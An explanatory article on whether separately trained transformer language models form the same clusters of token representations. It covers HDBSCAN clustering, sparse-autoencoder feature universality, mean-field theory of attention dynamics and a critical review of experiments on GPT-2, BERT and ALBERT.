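# Whether transformer language models share clusters of token representations, compared with the universality of sparse-autoencoder features

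## What are token clusters, and what would it mean for models to share them?

A transformer language model turns each word or piece of a word in its input into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and changes that vector many times before making a prediction. At many points along the way, some vectors lie close together with emptier space around them, and these groups are called token clusters. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, do not yet know whether separately trained models form the same clusters. They have done much more work on a related question, whether separately trained models contain the same sparse-autoencoder features, and the answer so far is that they share some of them.

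### Tokens, layers and distances

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, a rare word is usually several, and punctuation marks have their own tokens. A lookup table gives each vocabulary entry a starting vector, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-2 family has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, and the largest has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per vector. Inside a layer, the attention mechanism updates each token's vector with information from other tokens in the sequence. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) models this as an interaction between pairs of tokens, similar to how physicists model particles.

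Each layer adds its output to each token's vector instead of replacing it, so one running vector per token passes through the whole network. This is the residual stream, which Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes as the place where researchers often look for a model's concepts. A token representation is the value of that vector at one layer. The word "bank" therefore has one representation per layer, and these differ between texts because attention mixes in information from the surrounding tokens.

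To say that two representations are close, one needs a measure. Most work on clusters uses the angle between the vectors, through cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

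The vectors in a residual stream share a large common offset from the origin, which inflates every cosine similarity between them. For example, the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have similarity 0. Adding (10, 10) to both raises the similarity to 220/221, about 0.995, although the points are exactly as far apart as before. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) subtracts the offset before measuring angles. The LessWrong experiments that prompted the question about shared clusters scale each vector to length one and cluster the results without subtracting the offset. So "clusters by cosine distance" can refer to somewhat different groupings in different studies.

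Those experiments find their groups with HDBSCAN, a method that looks for dense regions with sparse space between them. The documentation of the hdbscan software library compares the dense regions to islands in a sea, and the procedure goes roughly as follows. Each point $a$ gets a core distance, $\mathrm{core}_k(a)$, which is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour: small in a crowd, large in the open. The method then swaps the plain distance between two points for

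$$\max\{\mathrm{core}_k(a),\ \mathrm{core}_k(b),\ d(a,b)\}$$

This leaves crowded points where they are and pushes isolated points away from everything else. HDBSCAN then, in effect, links all the points and cuts the links from longest to shortest, so the cloud breaks into smaller and smaller pieces. If a piece below a minimum size breaks off, HDBSCAN treats its points as having dropped out of the cluster. If both pieces are big enough, it records a split. It keeps the groups that hold together over the widest range of cuts, but never a group along with one of its own subgroups. It labels the remaining points −1, which means "unclustered".

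The researcher sets $k$ and the minimum cluster size, and these affect the number of clusters. Much of the method's appeal is that the researcher does not have to set that number directly. The LessWrong experiments use a minimum size of 2, so a single pair of tokens can count as a cluster. They also leave around half of all tokens unclustered, and anyone who claims that two models share clusters has to account for those tokens.

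### Sparse autoencoders and their features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) analyses the same representations in another way. It is a separate, small network that learns to rewrite a representation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, the rewritten version is

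$$\hat{x}=W'\,\sigma(Wx+b)$$

$W$ and $b$ compute a score for every dictionary entry, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ turns the scores into strengths, and each column of $W'$ is the direction for one entry. Training reduces the error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ while keeping most entries inactive on any one token. An SAE feature is one dictionary entry, consisting of a direction and the strength with which it is active on each token. Lan and colleagues use a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2,304 numbers per vector.

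People also use "feature" more loosely, for any internal representation that responds to a concept, whether or not an SAE has found it. Lan and colleagues state that they do not measure how well SAE features capture these "true" features.

A token can have many active SAE features but belongs to at most one cluster, and this difference matters most for the comparison. Suppose "In" opens a sentence in a medical article. An SAE could represent it with separate features for prepositions, sentence openings and medical contexts, each with its own strength. A clustering has to put it in one group or leave it out.

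### Where the question came from

Interest in clusters began with theory. *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski et al., 2023) treats a simplified transformer as a system of moving particles, one per token. In this model, the tokens quickly gather into a few clusters, which then merge in pairs, much more slowly, until all the tokens are at one point. The clusters are metastable, meaning they last for many layers before they merge.

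In 2026 a project on LessWrong, a forum with a large AI readership, began looking for such states in real models. *Part 1* of the planned series of about ten posts covers the GPT-2 family and two Google models, BERT and ALBERT (the latter applies the same layer repeatedly). A companion post plotted the number of HDBSCAN clusters against depth and found it near 50 in all the trained models, despite their different sizes and tokenizers. It then raises the questions of whether the clusters do something similar across models and whether they have a universality like the "quasi-universality" of SAE dictionary entries.

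The post raises that question but does not test it. It counts the clusters in each model without checking whether different models' clusters contain the same tokens, and its conclusion lists universality among the open questions.

Lan and colleagues define universality as the hypothesis that different models converge on similar representations of concepts. "Quasi-universal" is weaker and vaguer. It can mean that many but not all models have a structure, or that the match between models is close but inexact. Either reading is defensible for SAE features, since some features recur from one SAE to the next and a notable share do not. Applying either term to clusters first requires defining "cluster", because researchers use the word for at least three different things.

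### Three things that go by the name of clusters

The LessWrong project studies in-text clusters, which are groups among the tokens of one text. Its prompts are mostly 300 to 500 tokens long and include part of a Wikipedia article on Charlotte Brontë, a passage of the *Iliad* and some Python code. HDBSCAN runs separately on each prompt and each layer, so an in-text cluster is a set of positions in one document at one layer, such as the 12th, 80th and 211th tokens at layer 9. A new document produces new clusters. Even saying that a cluster "persists" from one layer to another requires a rule for matching groups. *Part 1* compares the membership of groups in neighbouring layers of one model. It scores each pair of groups by the number of tokens they share divided by the number in either, then picks the matching with the greatest total overlap.

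Other researchers pool token occurrences from a large corpus and look for groups in the whole pool. The LessWrong post *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* does this for one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba. It collects nearly 25 million representations from 50,000 documents, each cut off after 512 tokens. A standard method, k-means, sorts them into 64 groups around average points, and repeatedly splitting groups in two brings the total to 2,048. Several of these corpus clusters consist of the word "in": one for its use after a verb, one for medical contexts, and one for the start of a sentence. A corpus cluster is more like a category than a set of places in a document, since a given text may contain two of its members or none.

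The number of clusters also means something different for a corpus. In k-means, the researcher chooses the number. Rumbelow's method uses a distance threshold instead. Each incoming representation joins the nearest existing region if it falls within the threshold, and otherwise starts a new one. On a single layer of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, thresholds from coarse to fine produced from 226 to 18,674 regions. Both methods assign every token to a cluster or region in the final assignment. A count of 50 from HDBSCAN on a 400-token prompt and a count of 2,048 from k-means on a corpus therefore don't estimate the same quantity.

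Vocabulary clusters are groups of embeddings, the starting vectors in a model's lookup table. Each vocabulary entry has one fixed embedding, whatever the text. The uses of "in" that Qwen's layer 20 separates therefore all start with the same vector, as long as the spelling is the same. Work on embeddings often concerns the overall shape they form more than any groups among them. For example, *Mapping the semantic void* reports that GPT-J's embeddings, which have 4,096 numbers each, lie where two hollow spheres of that many dimensions intersect.

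Two models that share one kind of cluster may not share another. They could group their vocabularies almost identically but separate the words of a given paragraph differently, because attention acts after the embedding lookup. They could also have the same broad corpus categories and still differ in which of the 400 tokens in one prompt end up nearest to each other. The LessWrong question concerns in-text clusters, so evidence about the other two kinds is relevant only with an argument connecting them to in-text clusters.

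### Four things that sharing could mean

Saying that two models "share" clusters could mean that their clusters match in number and size, or that they group the same tokens together. For example, "The cat slept. The dog barked." has eight tokens if every word and full stop counts as one. Suppose model A groups them by kind: the two "The"s, "cat" with "dog", "slept" with "barked", and the two full stops. Model B groups neighbours: each "The" with the noun after it, and each verb with its full stop. Both models have four clusters of two tokens each, but no two tokens grouped together in one model are grouped together in the other.

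So the weakest claim is that models have the same number of clusters. The observation of about 50 clusters is relevant to this claim, but the example shows why we can infer little from it about what the clusters contain.

A further claim is that clusters form and merge at similar relative depths in different models. Relative depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers, so layer 6 of 12 and layer 24 of 48 are both halfway. Suppose models A and B both go from four clusters to two at the halfway point. Model A could merge articles with nouns, and verbs with full stops, while model B merges the tokens of each sentence into one group. Their timing would match even though their clusters contain different tokens. This claim is not strictly stronger than the claim about count, since models could merge their clusters at the same depths while having different numbers of them, but it describes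 more of how the clusters develop. *Part 1* reports that clusters change at similar depths from prompt to prompt. That comparison is within a model, so it doesn't show whether the timing is similar in two different models.

The membership claim is that clusters in different models hold the same tokens, which is the natural reading of "the same clusters". It is hard to check because the items must be matched across models before their groupings can be compared, and models with different tokenizers may split a word in different places. For this reason, Lan and colleagues, who pair SAE features by how similarly they respond to each token, compare only models with a common tokenizer. In one experiment, Rumbelow avoids the problem by using the last token of each prompt to represent the whole prompt. The matching starts with the prompt that founded a region in model A and finds the region of model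 B where that prompt lands. It then takes the prompt that founded the model B region and finds where it lands in model A. The two regions correspond if that prompt lands in the original model A region.

Models may also share clusters only partly, agreeing on one text but not another, or in early layers but not late ones. Some agreement may be trivial. If two models both group all the commas in a paragraph together, that may only be because each model gives every comma the same initial embedding.

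The strongest claim is that the clusters play the same part in each model's computation. Identical membership would not establish this, because one model might rely on a grouping to make its predictions while no later layer of another model uses it. To test the claim, researchers have to change the representations and see how the output changes. *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* reports one such intervention. In a prompt ending in "import java", the experiment replaces the representation of the last token with one that points towards the centre of a different cluster, whose members are mostly the token "org" in Java import paths. The model then continues with names from the `org` family of packages instead of the `java` family.

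That is a real effect on behaviour, but the post illustrates it with two interventions in one model, and the effect may not depend on clusters. If later layers respond to a vector's direction, moving the vector should change the output whether or not the representations form separate groups. To test whether clusters in two models share a function, researchers would need to match the clusters, show that pushing a token into each has matching effects, and find some evidence that the grouping matters beyond the direction.

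### Why the answer matters

Interpretability work is laborious, and much of it uses small, familiar models. The LessWrong project chose GPT-2 partly because researchers in the field know it well. Whether the results apply to other models depends on how much internal structure the models share. Lan and colleagues say the practical reason to study universality is that it would let researchers transfer methods between models, including steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's representations to shift its output.

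How much a researcher could carry over from one model to another depends on which claim is true. A shared count would be of almost no use, because knowing that a second model also has about 50 clusters on a text doesn't help a researcher guess what any of them contains. Shared timing would suggest which layers to examine first. If membership were shared, a researcher could reuse one model's cluster labels for another. Shared function would give researchers reason to expect an intervention designed on one model to work on the other.

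Lan and colleagues propose that even when two SAEs learn different features, the features may be arranged in similar ways, so that a suitable transformation, such as a rotation, maps one arrangement roughly onto the other. Researchers could then use that transformation to move a steering vector between models, even without an exact match for every feature.

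## Why would token representations form clusters in a transformer?

Attention adds to each token's vector a weighted average of the vectors of other tokens. If the largest weights go to tokens whose vectors are already similar, those tokens move closer together, which increases their weights on each other and brings them closer still. In *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, Borjan Geshkovski, Cyril Letrouit, Yury Polyanskiy and Philippe Rigollet develop this feedback into a theory of why clusters form. They prove their theorems for a much simpler system than a real transformer, so it matters which simplifications each result needs.

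### Tokens as particles on a sphere

A real attention layer uses three learned matrices. The query matrix $Q$ and the key matrix $K$ produce a score, $\langle Qx_i,Kx_j\rangle$, which determines the weight of token $j$ in the average for token $i$. The angle brackets mean the inner product, written $x\cdot y$ in the formula for cosine similarity. The value matrix $V$ transforms $x_j$ before it enters the average. The basic version of the theory replaces all three matrices with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, so the score is the inner product of the two token vectors.

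The theory also fixes every vector's length at one, as an idealisation of the normalisation step that keeps vectors from growing out of control in real transformers. The tokens become points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and their inner products equal their cosine similarities. Depth becomes a continuous time $t$, with each layer as one step of the motion. For token $i$ among $n$ tokens, the equation of motion is

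$$\dot{x}_i=\mathbf{P}^{\perp}_{x_i}\left(\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}\,x_j\right),\qquad Z_i=\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_k\rangle}$$

The expression in brackets is the weighted average, and $Z_i$ makes the weights add up to one. The operator $\mathbf{P}^{\perp}_{x}$ removes the part of the pull that would lift the token off the sphere, and is defined by $\mathbf{P}^{\perp}_{x}y=y-\langle x,y\rangle x$. Every token attracts every other because all the weights are positive.

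The constant $\beta$, which physicists call an inverse temperature, sets how sharply attention concentrates. At $\beta=0$ a token gives equal weight to all tokens, while at large $\beta$ it gives almost all its weight to itself and its nearest neighbours. A real model has no separate setting for $\beta$, but the size of $Q$ and $K$, together with a fixed scaling factor, has the same effect. *Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe* (2025) notes that the tokens' motion closely resembles mean shift, a clustering method from the 1970s that repeatedly moves points towards the average of their neighbours.

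### Two tokens

With two tokens, one can work out the motion by hand. Let $\theta$ be the angle between them. Each token gives the other the weight

$$a=\frac{e^{\beta\cos\theta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{\beta\cos\theta}}$$

and keeps the rest for itself, which doesn't move it. The part of the pull that runs along the sphere has size $a\sin\theta$. Both tokens move, so the angle closes at a speed of $2a\sin\theta$. Here are the speeds in radians per unit of time, and the total time the pair needs to go from 90 degrees to 20:

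| | Speed at 90° | Speed at 60° | Speed at 20° | Time from 90° to 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=1$ | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.33 | about 2.2 |
| $\beta=9$ | 0.00025 | 0.019 | 0.25 | about 460 |

For $\beta=1$, the angle between two tokens has little effect on how fast they move together. For $\beta=9$, the pair moves about a thousand times faster at 20 degrees than at 90. A pair that starts 20 degrees apart closes to 5 degrees in about 1.6 units of time, while a perpendicular pair has hardly moved. When there are many tokens on the sphere, the close ones merge almost at once into groups, which then take a very long time to merge with each other.

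The theory also summarises the state of all the tokens in one number, the interaction energy:

$$E_\beta=\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\left(e^{\beta\cos\theta_{ij}}\right)$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between tokens $i$ and $j$, and the mean runs over all $n^2$ ordered pairs, including each token paired with itself. Closer pairs contribute more, so the energy is highest when all the tokens sit at one point. In physics one usually expects energy to fall, but here the motion raises it. For two tokens at $\beta=1$, going from 90 degrees to 60 achieves about 38% of the possible rise. At $\beta=9$ it achieves about 1%. The energy is almost flat while groups are far apart, so they have very little slope to climb. (In trained models the picture is less tidy: *Part 1* found no trained model in which the energy rose steadily, although it generally did with random weights.)

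### Where the tokens end up

The central theorem is that, under the equation above in three or more dimensions, all the tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement. This holds for any number of tokens and any $\beta\ge 0$. The exceptions include two tokens at exactly opposite ends of the sphere, but a random starting arrangement has zero probability of being one.

The proof first shows that the tokens must settle at a stationary point, where the energy's slope is zero, because their motion always increases the energy and the energy is a smooth enough function. It then shows that every stationary point except full collapse is a saddle, where some small push would increase the energy further, and that almost no starting positions lead to a saddle. The argument fails on a circle, the two-dimensional case. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* reports that a 2025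 proof covers this case and slightly negative values of $\beta$.

Tokens collapse toward a common point exponentially fast if they all start in the same half of the sphere. This holds for any matrices $Q$ and $K$, as long as $V$ is the identity. Tokens placed at random automatically start in the same half when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so a 400-token prompt would meet this condition if its tokens started at random. The collapse can still be slow, because its rate shrinks exponentially as $\beta$ grows.

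Taken literally, the theorem implies that a deep enough transformer would make all its token representations identical. *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* notes that transformers don't behave this way in practice, and proposes metastability as the explanation. In simulations on the circle, tokens settled into two groups at $\beta=4$ and three at $\beta=9$, and stayed in those groups for some time. The paper leaves proving metastability as an open problem.

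### Why the groups last

Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, supplied a proof for tokens that start in separate groups. Each group must fit inside a small cap on the sphere, of size $\varepsilon$, and the caps must be far enough apart. Let $\alpha$ be the highest cosine similarity between tokens in different caps (after a slight enlargement of the caps). The condition is

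$$1-\alpha-8\varepsilon-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{2n^2}{\varepsilon}>0$$

Each group then tightens until its members are exponentially close, and the tokens stay in their enlarged caps for a time of at least $\frac{\varepsilon}{n}e^{(1-\alpha)\beta}$. This minimum time grows exponentially with $\beta$, and faster when the groups are further apart.

The condition is strict. For 400 tokens, with $\alpha=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it requires $\beta$ to exceed about 24. But metastability can also occur when the condition is far from met. In one simulation with five tokens at random positions on a circle and $\beta=4$, the tokens within each of two groups had essentially merged by time 9, but the groups remained separate until about time 356. After such a long separation, groups come together quickly. Geshkovski and colleagues show that, for suitable initial positions and very large $\beta$,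 the energy follows a staircase, staying flat for long periods while groups remain separate and jumping when two of them merge.

The theorem assumes that the groups already exist and proves that they last. It doesn't explain how they form from scattered tokens, and that part of the theory is incomplete. Other mathematicians have proved that tokens starting almost evenly spread over the sphere gather into loose clusters, but not tightly enough to meet the condition above.

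In some cases no intermediate groups form. If every pair of tokens starts at 90 degrees, the angles between pairs stay equal to one another as they shrink, and all the tokens converge together. Random vectors in a very high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so they behave in almost the same way. Separate groups in the model therefore depend on an uneven starting arrangement. In a real transformer, that unevenness comes from the embeddings, to which many models add a code for each token's position in the text. Training shapes the embeddings, so the starting arrangement already reflects something learned before the first attention step is applied.

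### Causal masks and learned weights

In the equation of motion every token attends to every other, but GPT-style models use a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) proves that when $V$ is the identity, the tokens still collapse to a single point from almost every starting configuration, with no conditions on $Q$, $K$ or $\beta$. That point is the first token's starting position, because the first token attends only to itself and so never moves.

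Long before that, their simulations show metastable clusters. With 200 tokens on a circle and $\beta=64$, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and barely moved until at least time 500. The order of the tokens helps determine where such clusters form. Suppose we go through the text from the beginning and mark a token as a centre whenever it is further than a set distance from every centre already marked. In the simulations, these tokens, called Rényi centres, quickly attract a large share of the others. A stricter kind of centre, which must be far from every earlier token, provably stays almost still for a long time. Nobody has yet proved that these centres gather the rest of the tokens before drifting themselves.

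The number of centres grows in proportion to $\beta^{(d-1)/2}$. Attraction weakens rapidly beyond a distance of about $1/\sqrt{\beta}$, so sharper attention (larger $\beta$) leaves room for more centres.

With a learned $V$, the end state may be quite different. An eigenvector of $V$ is a direction that $V$ only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which $V$ multiplies it. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet conjecture, from partial analysis and simulations, that the largest eigenvalue determines the end state. If it is positive and belongs to a single direction, the tokens should end up at two opposite points. If it is negative, the tokens repel each other and should end up as spread-out clouds. In the trained ALBERT model, some attention heads (the attention mechanisms that run in parallel within a layer) do have a negative largest eigenvalue. Learned attention can therefore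 push tokens apart, which cannot happen in the identity model.

Clusters can still form with more general weights. *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* simulates 32 tokens in 128 dimensions with several random choices of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and metastable regions appeared in every simulation. Most real models also have different matrices at every layer. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) compares a token under changing attention to a ball on a hill whose summit moves, and uses a minimal model of this kind to explain how such changes can produce metastable groups. These results make clustering plausible for trained weights, but they don't prove that it occurs.

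### Residual streams, feed-forward layers and depth

The sphere model idealises Post-LN transformers, which normalise each token's vector after every update. GPT-2 and many later models instead use Pre-LN, which normalises a copy of the vector before attention and adds attention's output to the original. The original vector's length can change, so the residual stream in these models doesn't stay on a sphere.

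*Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) handles the difference by tracking only each vector's direction. In a Pre-LN model, the direction follows the same equation, but with its speed divided by the vector's length. A token whose vector is ten times as long therefore turns ten times as slowly under the same pull. With identity matrices and random starts, the directions still converge to one point, unless the growth of at least one vector's length keeps stalling. That exception disappears when the number of tokens $n$ is less than $e^{\beta}$ (for 400 tokens, when $\beta$ is above about 6).

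Normalisation affects the speed of clustering more than the end result. If tokens start out perpendicular, the rate at which their cosine similarity increases eventually decays as $e^{-2t}$ under Post-LN but only as $1/t^3$ under Pre-LN, so a Pre-LN model spreads its clustering over many more layers. Two models that differ only in normalisation could therefore form and merge clusters at different depths.

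Removing normalisation changes the geometry again. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) analyses this case and finds that, when $V$ is the identity, suitably rescaled tokens gather towards the corners of a many-sided solid. Several clusters can then persist indefinitely rather than being only metastable.

Most of the theorems also leave out feed-forward layers, which is a bigger omission. These small networks alternate with attention, process each token separately, and hold much of what the model has learned. They have no built-in tendency to draw tokens together, and could separate two tokens that attention has just brought together. Some researchers have included them through approximations. *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics* (2026), which studies symmetric weight matrices, still omits the feed-forward layer and puts the tokens on a unit sphere.

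The collapse theorems also concern the limit of infinite time, while the largest GPT-2 has 48 layers. If one layer counted as one unit of time, the perpendicular pair at $\beta=9$ would still be more than 80 degrees apart after the last layer. This conversion is rough because the size of $V$ also affects how far a token moves in each layer. Still, any clusters in a real model should correspond to the early and middle stages of the theoretical motion, so metastability is more relevant to them than the final collapse.

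### Why clustering does not imply the same clusters

The theory gives a reason to expect clusters in any model whose attention mostly draws similar tokens together, but no comparable reason to expect two models with different weights to group the same tokens. In the equation, which tokens cluster together depends on where they start and on which differences between them the weights emphasize, and training determines both.

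Starting positions alone can change which tokens cluster together. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) summarises an earlier theorem in which the tokens' initial values determine the objects they cluster around. In an example with $\beta=9$, "cat" starts at 0 degrees on a circle and "ran" at 90. In model A, "dog" starts at 20 degrees, gives "cat" over 200 times as much weight as "ran", and soon joins it. In model B, "dog" starts at 70 degrees and joins "ran" instead. The two motions are mirror images, so the models have the same number of clusters at every moment and their clusters merge at the same time, but they group "dog" with different tokens.

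Two models with the same starting positions can also form different clusters if their weights differ. Suppose each token's vector records both its part of speech and its topic. A model whose $Q$ and $K$ magnify differences in part of speech will group nouns with nouns, while one whose $Q$ and $K$ magnify differences in topic will group a medical noun with a medical verb. Both models would fit the theory equally well.

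The theory also doesn't explain why so many models have about 50 clusters. The number of Rényi centres depends on $\beta$ and on the dimension of the space. For a learned $V$, Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet suggest replacing that dimension with the smaller number of directions that $V$ favours. The equations don't require these quantities to be the same across GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT.

In the identity model, two transformers would form the same clusters at the same times if their starting token arrangements differed only by a rotation. This is because the model uses only the inner products between tokens, which stay the same when all the tokens are rotated together. With learned matrices, the weights would also have to match under the same rotation. The case for shared clusters therefore depends on whether training gives different transformers similar arrangements and weights, which the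 theory doesn't address because it takes both as inputs.

Approximate similarity might not be enough for two models to form the same clusters. A small shift in the starting position of a token about halfway between two groups can change which one it joins, so the models' clusters could share a core but differ at the edges. Some overlap could also come from the text itself, since models with the same tokenizer process the same tokens in the same order. With a causal mask, the first token is always a centre, so if both models form a cluster around it, that may reflect the mask more than anything the models learned.

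## Do trained models form clusters, and what recurs from one model to the next?

The theory doesn't describe how training affects clusters. The LessWrong project measured clusters in eight trained models and found about 50 in each. However, all eight models processed the same texts, and the settings of the clustering method favour a count of a few dozen, whatever the model has learned.

### Models, texts and controls

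*Part 1*, whose full title is *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, and its companion post cover much the same experiments. The trained models are GPT-2 in four sizes, BERT in two and ALBERT in two. ALBERT applies a single layer repeatedly, so it can run for more passes than it did in training. ALBERT-base trained with 12 passes and ALBERT-xlarge with 24, and both run for up to 48 in the experiments.

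Besides the Brontë article, the *Iliad* and the Python code, the prompts include a letter from 1861, an academic text, a passage of Camus in French and some mathematics in LaTeX. The longest have about 512 tokens. Two other prompts are a pair of unrelated sentences with about 23 tokens and a long string of full stops as a control.

The experimenters also ran GPT-2 Large and ALBERT-base with random weights of the same overall size as the trained ones, according to the companion post. Anything an untrained model shares with a trained one must come from the architecture, the text or the method of measurement. Each control seems to use only one set of random weights, which leaves open how much the results would vary with another.

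These are small models from 2018 and 2019, and neither post has been peer-reviewed. The four GPT-2 models share a tokenizer and training data, so the eight models are not eight independent tests.

### Training keeps tokens apart

To see how tightly the tokens crowd together, the experimenters counted the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9, which means an angle of less than about 26 degrees. *Part 1* gives these shares:

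| Model | Share of token pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | reaches 0.87–0.97 |
| GPT-2 Large and XL | about 0.01–0.16 |
| ALBERT-base, 12 passes | about 0 |
| ALBERT-base, extended run | about 1 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, 48 passes | below about 0.30 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | levels off at about 0.75 |
| ALBERT-base, untrained | 1 by about the third pass |

In both comparisons, tokens are closer together in the untrained model than in the trained one. The tokens in trained ALBERT-base collapse to a single direction only when the model runs well past the 12 passes it was trained for.

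HDBSCAN puts roughly half of the tokens into clusters in both trained and untrained models. The trained models have about 50 clusters, while untrained ALBERT has about 35 before it collapses, and untrained GPT-2 Large has slightly fewer. The untrained models' clusters must therefore be larger on average. They also lie closer together. In untrained GPT-2 Large, even tokens from different clusters are at small angles to each other, while in the trained version, pairs from the same cluster stand out clearly from all other pairs.

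The experimenters conclude that the architecture drives tokens towards collapse and that training adjusts the weights to counteract this. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) reports that training also changes the outcome in a toy model, where particles on a circle stand in for tokens. Without training, the particles quickly gather in one place and stay there. With training, they still gather at first, but near the last layers they either spread out or move elsewhere as a group. In trained GPT-2 Large, by contrast, most tokens stay apart in the middle layers too.

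Tokens in untrained GPT-2 Large do not fully collapse, possibly because the model's weights are random. In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) prove that randomness in the value matrices can prevent the collapse to one point that earlier theorems predict. Their proof is for a simplified transformer in the limit of infinitely many layers. The companion post gives a similar explanation, that each GPT-2 layer pulls the tokens towards a different point. ALBERT uses the same weights on every pass, so it keeps pulling them towards the same point.

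However, the share of close pairs is a poor measure of separate clusters. If 225 of 450 tokens form 50 clusters of equal size, only about 0.4% of all token pairs lie within a cluster. GPT-2 small's 87–97% therefore can't come from small, separate groups. Nearly all of its tokens must point in much the same direction. This could reflect their common offset, which neither post reports subtracting for the pair counts.

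The same table also shows that the number of clusters HDBSCAN finds depends little on how tightly the points are packed. If every distance in a cloud of points shrinks tenfold, HDBSCAN finds the same clusters, because it compares distances with one another. Two models can therefore both have 50 clusters even if one model's tokens fill a narrow cone and the other's spread widely.

### Falling energy

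The interaction energy only rises in the idealised theory. In every trained model, it ended higher than it started but fell by more than 0.1% at one or more layers, for every prompt and every value of $\beta$ tested. Some tokens must therefore move apart, which cannot happen when every token attracts every other.

The experimenters suspect the value matrix $V$, since a learned $V$ can repel or rotate tokens. Feed-forward layers are another possible cause, because the energy is calculated from representations that include their output.

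A fall in energy is not a reliable sign of learning, though. Untrained ALBERT's energy rose steadily at $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, but untrained GPT-2 Large's energy fell at some layers on most prompts. *Part 1* attributes these falls to rotations from the model's 36 different random layers. It also says that energy generally rises steadily with random weights, which fits ALBERT better than GPT-2. The companion post reports a steady rise for both. A blog post, *yet another training metric* (2025), points out that it isn't obvious whether a good model should have high or low interaction energy.

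### How long the clusters last

To test whether the clusters persist from layer to layer, the experimenters compared neighbouring layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities between tokens. The scores stayed close to 1 over long runs of layers, with occasional drops. Some of this stability comes from the residual stream, because each layer adds to the existing vectors, and a small addition leaves most similarities nearly unchanged.

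Tracking individual clusters is a more direct test. An experiment on the Brontë text tracked about 287 clusters in ALBERT-base over 48 passes. The average cluster lasted only about 5 passes, though the longest lasted about 27. There were roughly 57 mergers, mostly early on.

Even these lifespans may be overestimates. The tracking method accepts a match between layers if the two clusters share at least 10% of their combined distinct tokens. Two clusters of five tokens with only one in common share one of nine, or 11%, which is enough to count as the same cluster.

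Repeated runs produce the same stable layers and groups, which *Part 1* also treats as evidence. But a trained model computes the same vectors each time it processes the same text, and HDBSCAN then returns the same clusters, so the runs would agree even if the clusters were meaningless.

The post's claim that weights and architecture, not the prompt, drive the clustering is also too broad. The experimenters tested it by finding the first layer where the share of close pairs levels off. If that layer's standard deviation across prompts was below 2, they classed the timing as a property of the weights. ALBERT met this standard, but in the larger GPT-2 models the layer varied with the prompt. The test also ignores which tokens belong to which cluster, and total collapse can be misclassified as a stable period because the share of close pairs stays at 1.

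Collapse happens at different speeds in different models. ALBERT-base collapses within about 24 passes, while ALBERT-xlarge has not collapsed after 48. *Part 1* links the speed to the spectral radius of $V$ (the size of its largest eigenvalue) and uses it to extrapolate that ALBERT-xlarge would need about 75 passes. From GPT-2 medium to GPT-2 large, the average spectral radius falls from about 3.21 to 1.38, and a separate slow phase becomes visible. This fits the prediction by Karagodin and colleagues that the leading eigenvalue of $V$ matters most for where tokens end up. But the evidence comes from only a few models, and the calculation omits the matrix that carries attention's output back into the residual stream.

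The experimenters also took the two ALBERT models to refute a theorem that predicts faster convergence in higher dimensions, since the wider model collapses more slowly. But the models differ in their learned weights as well as their widths, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

### An artefact of the causal mask

If attention causes the clustering, tokens should attend mostly to tokens in their own cluster. The experimenters tested this by treating each attention head as a network, with tokens as points and attention weights as links. They computed each network's Fiedler value, which is close to 0 when the network nearly splits into separate groups and higher when attention mixes all the tokens. They classed heads below 0.3 as cluster-forming and heads above 0.7 as mixing.

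Every head in trained GPT-2 was classified as cluster-forming on every prompt, but so was every head in untrained GPT-2 Large, with a Fiedler value of about 0.000. Because random weights contain no learned grouping, the experimenters traced the result to the causal mask and suspended their claim about GPT-2.

The mask has this effect because the program, before computing the Fiedler value, rescales the table of attention weights until every row and every column adds up to 1. Under a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so its weight on itself must be 1, which is already the full total for the first column. Every later token's attention to the first token must then shrink to zero. That leaves the second token with only itself, and the same holds for each later token in turn. The rescaling therefore pushes every causal attention pattern towards one in which each token attends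 only to itself, which is as separated as a network can be.

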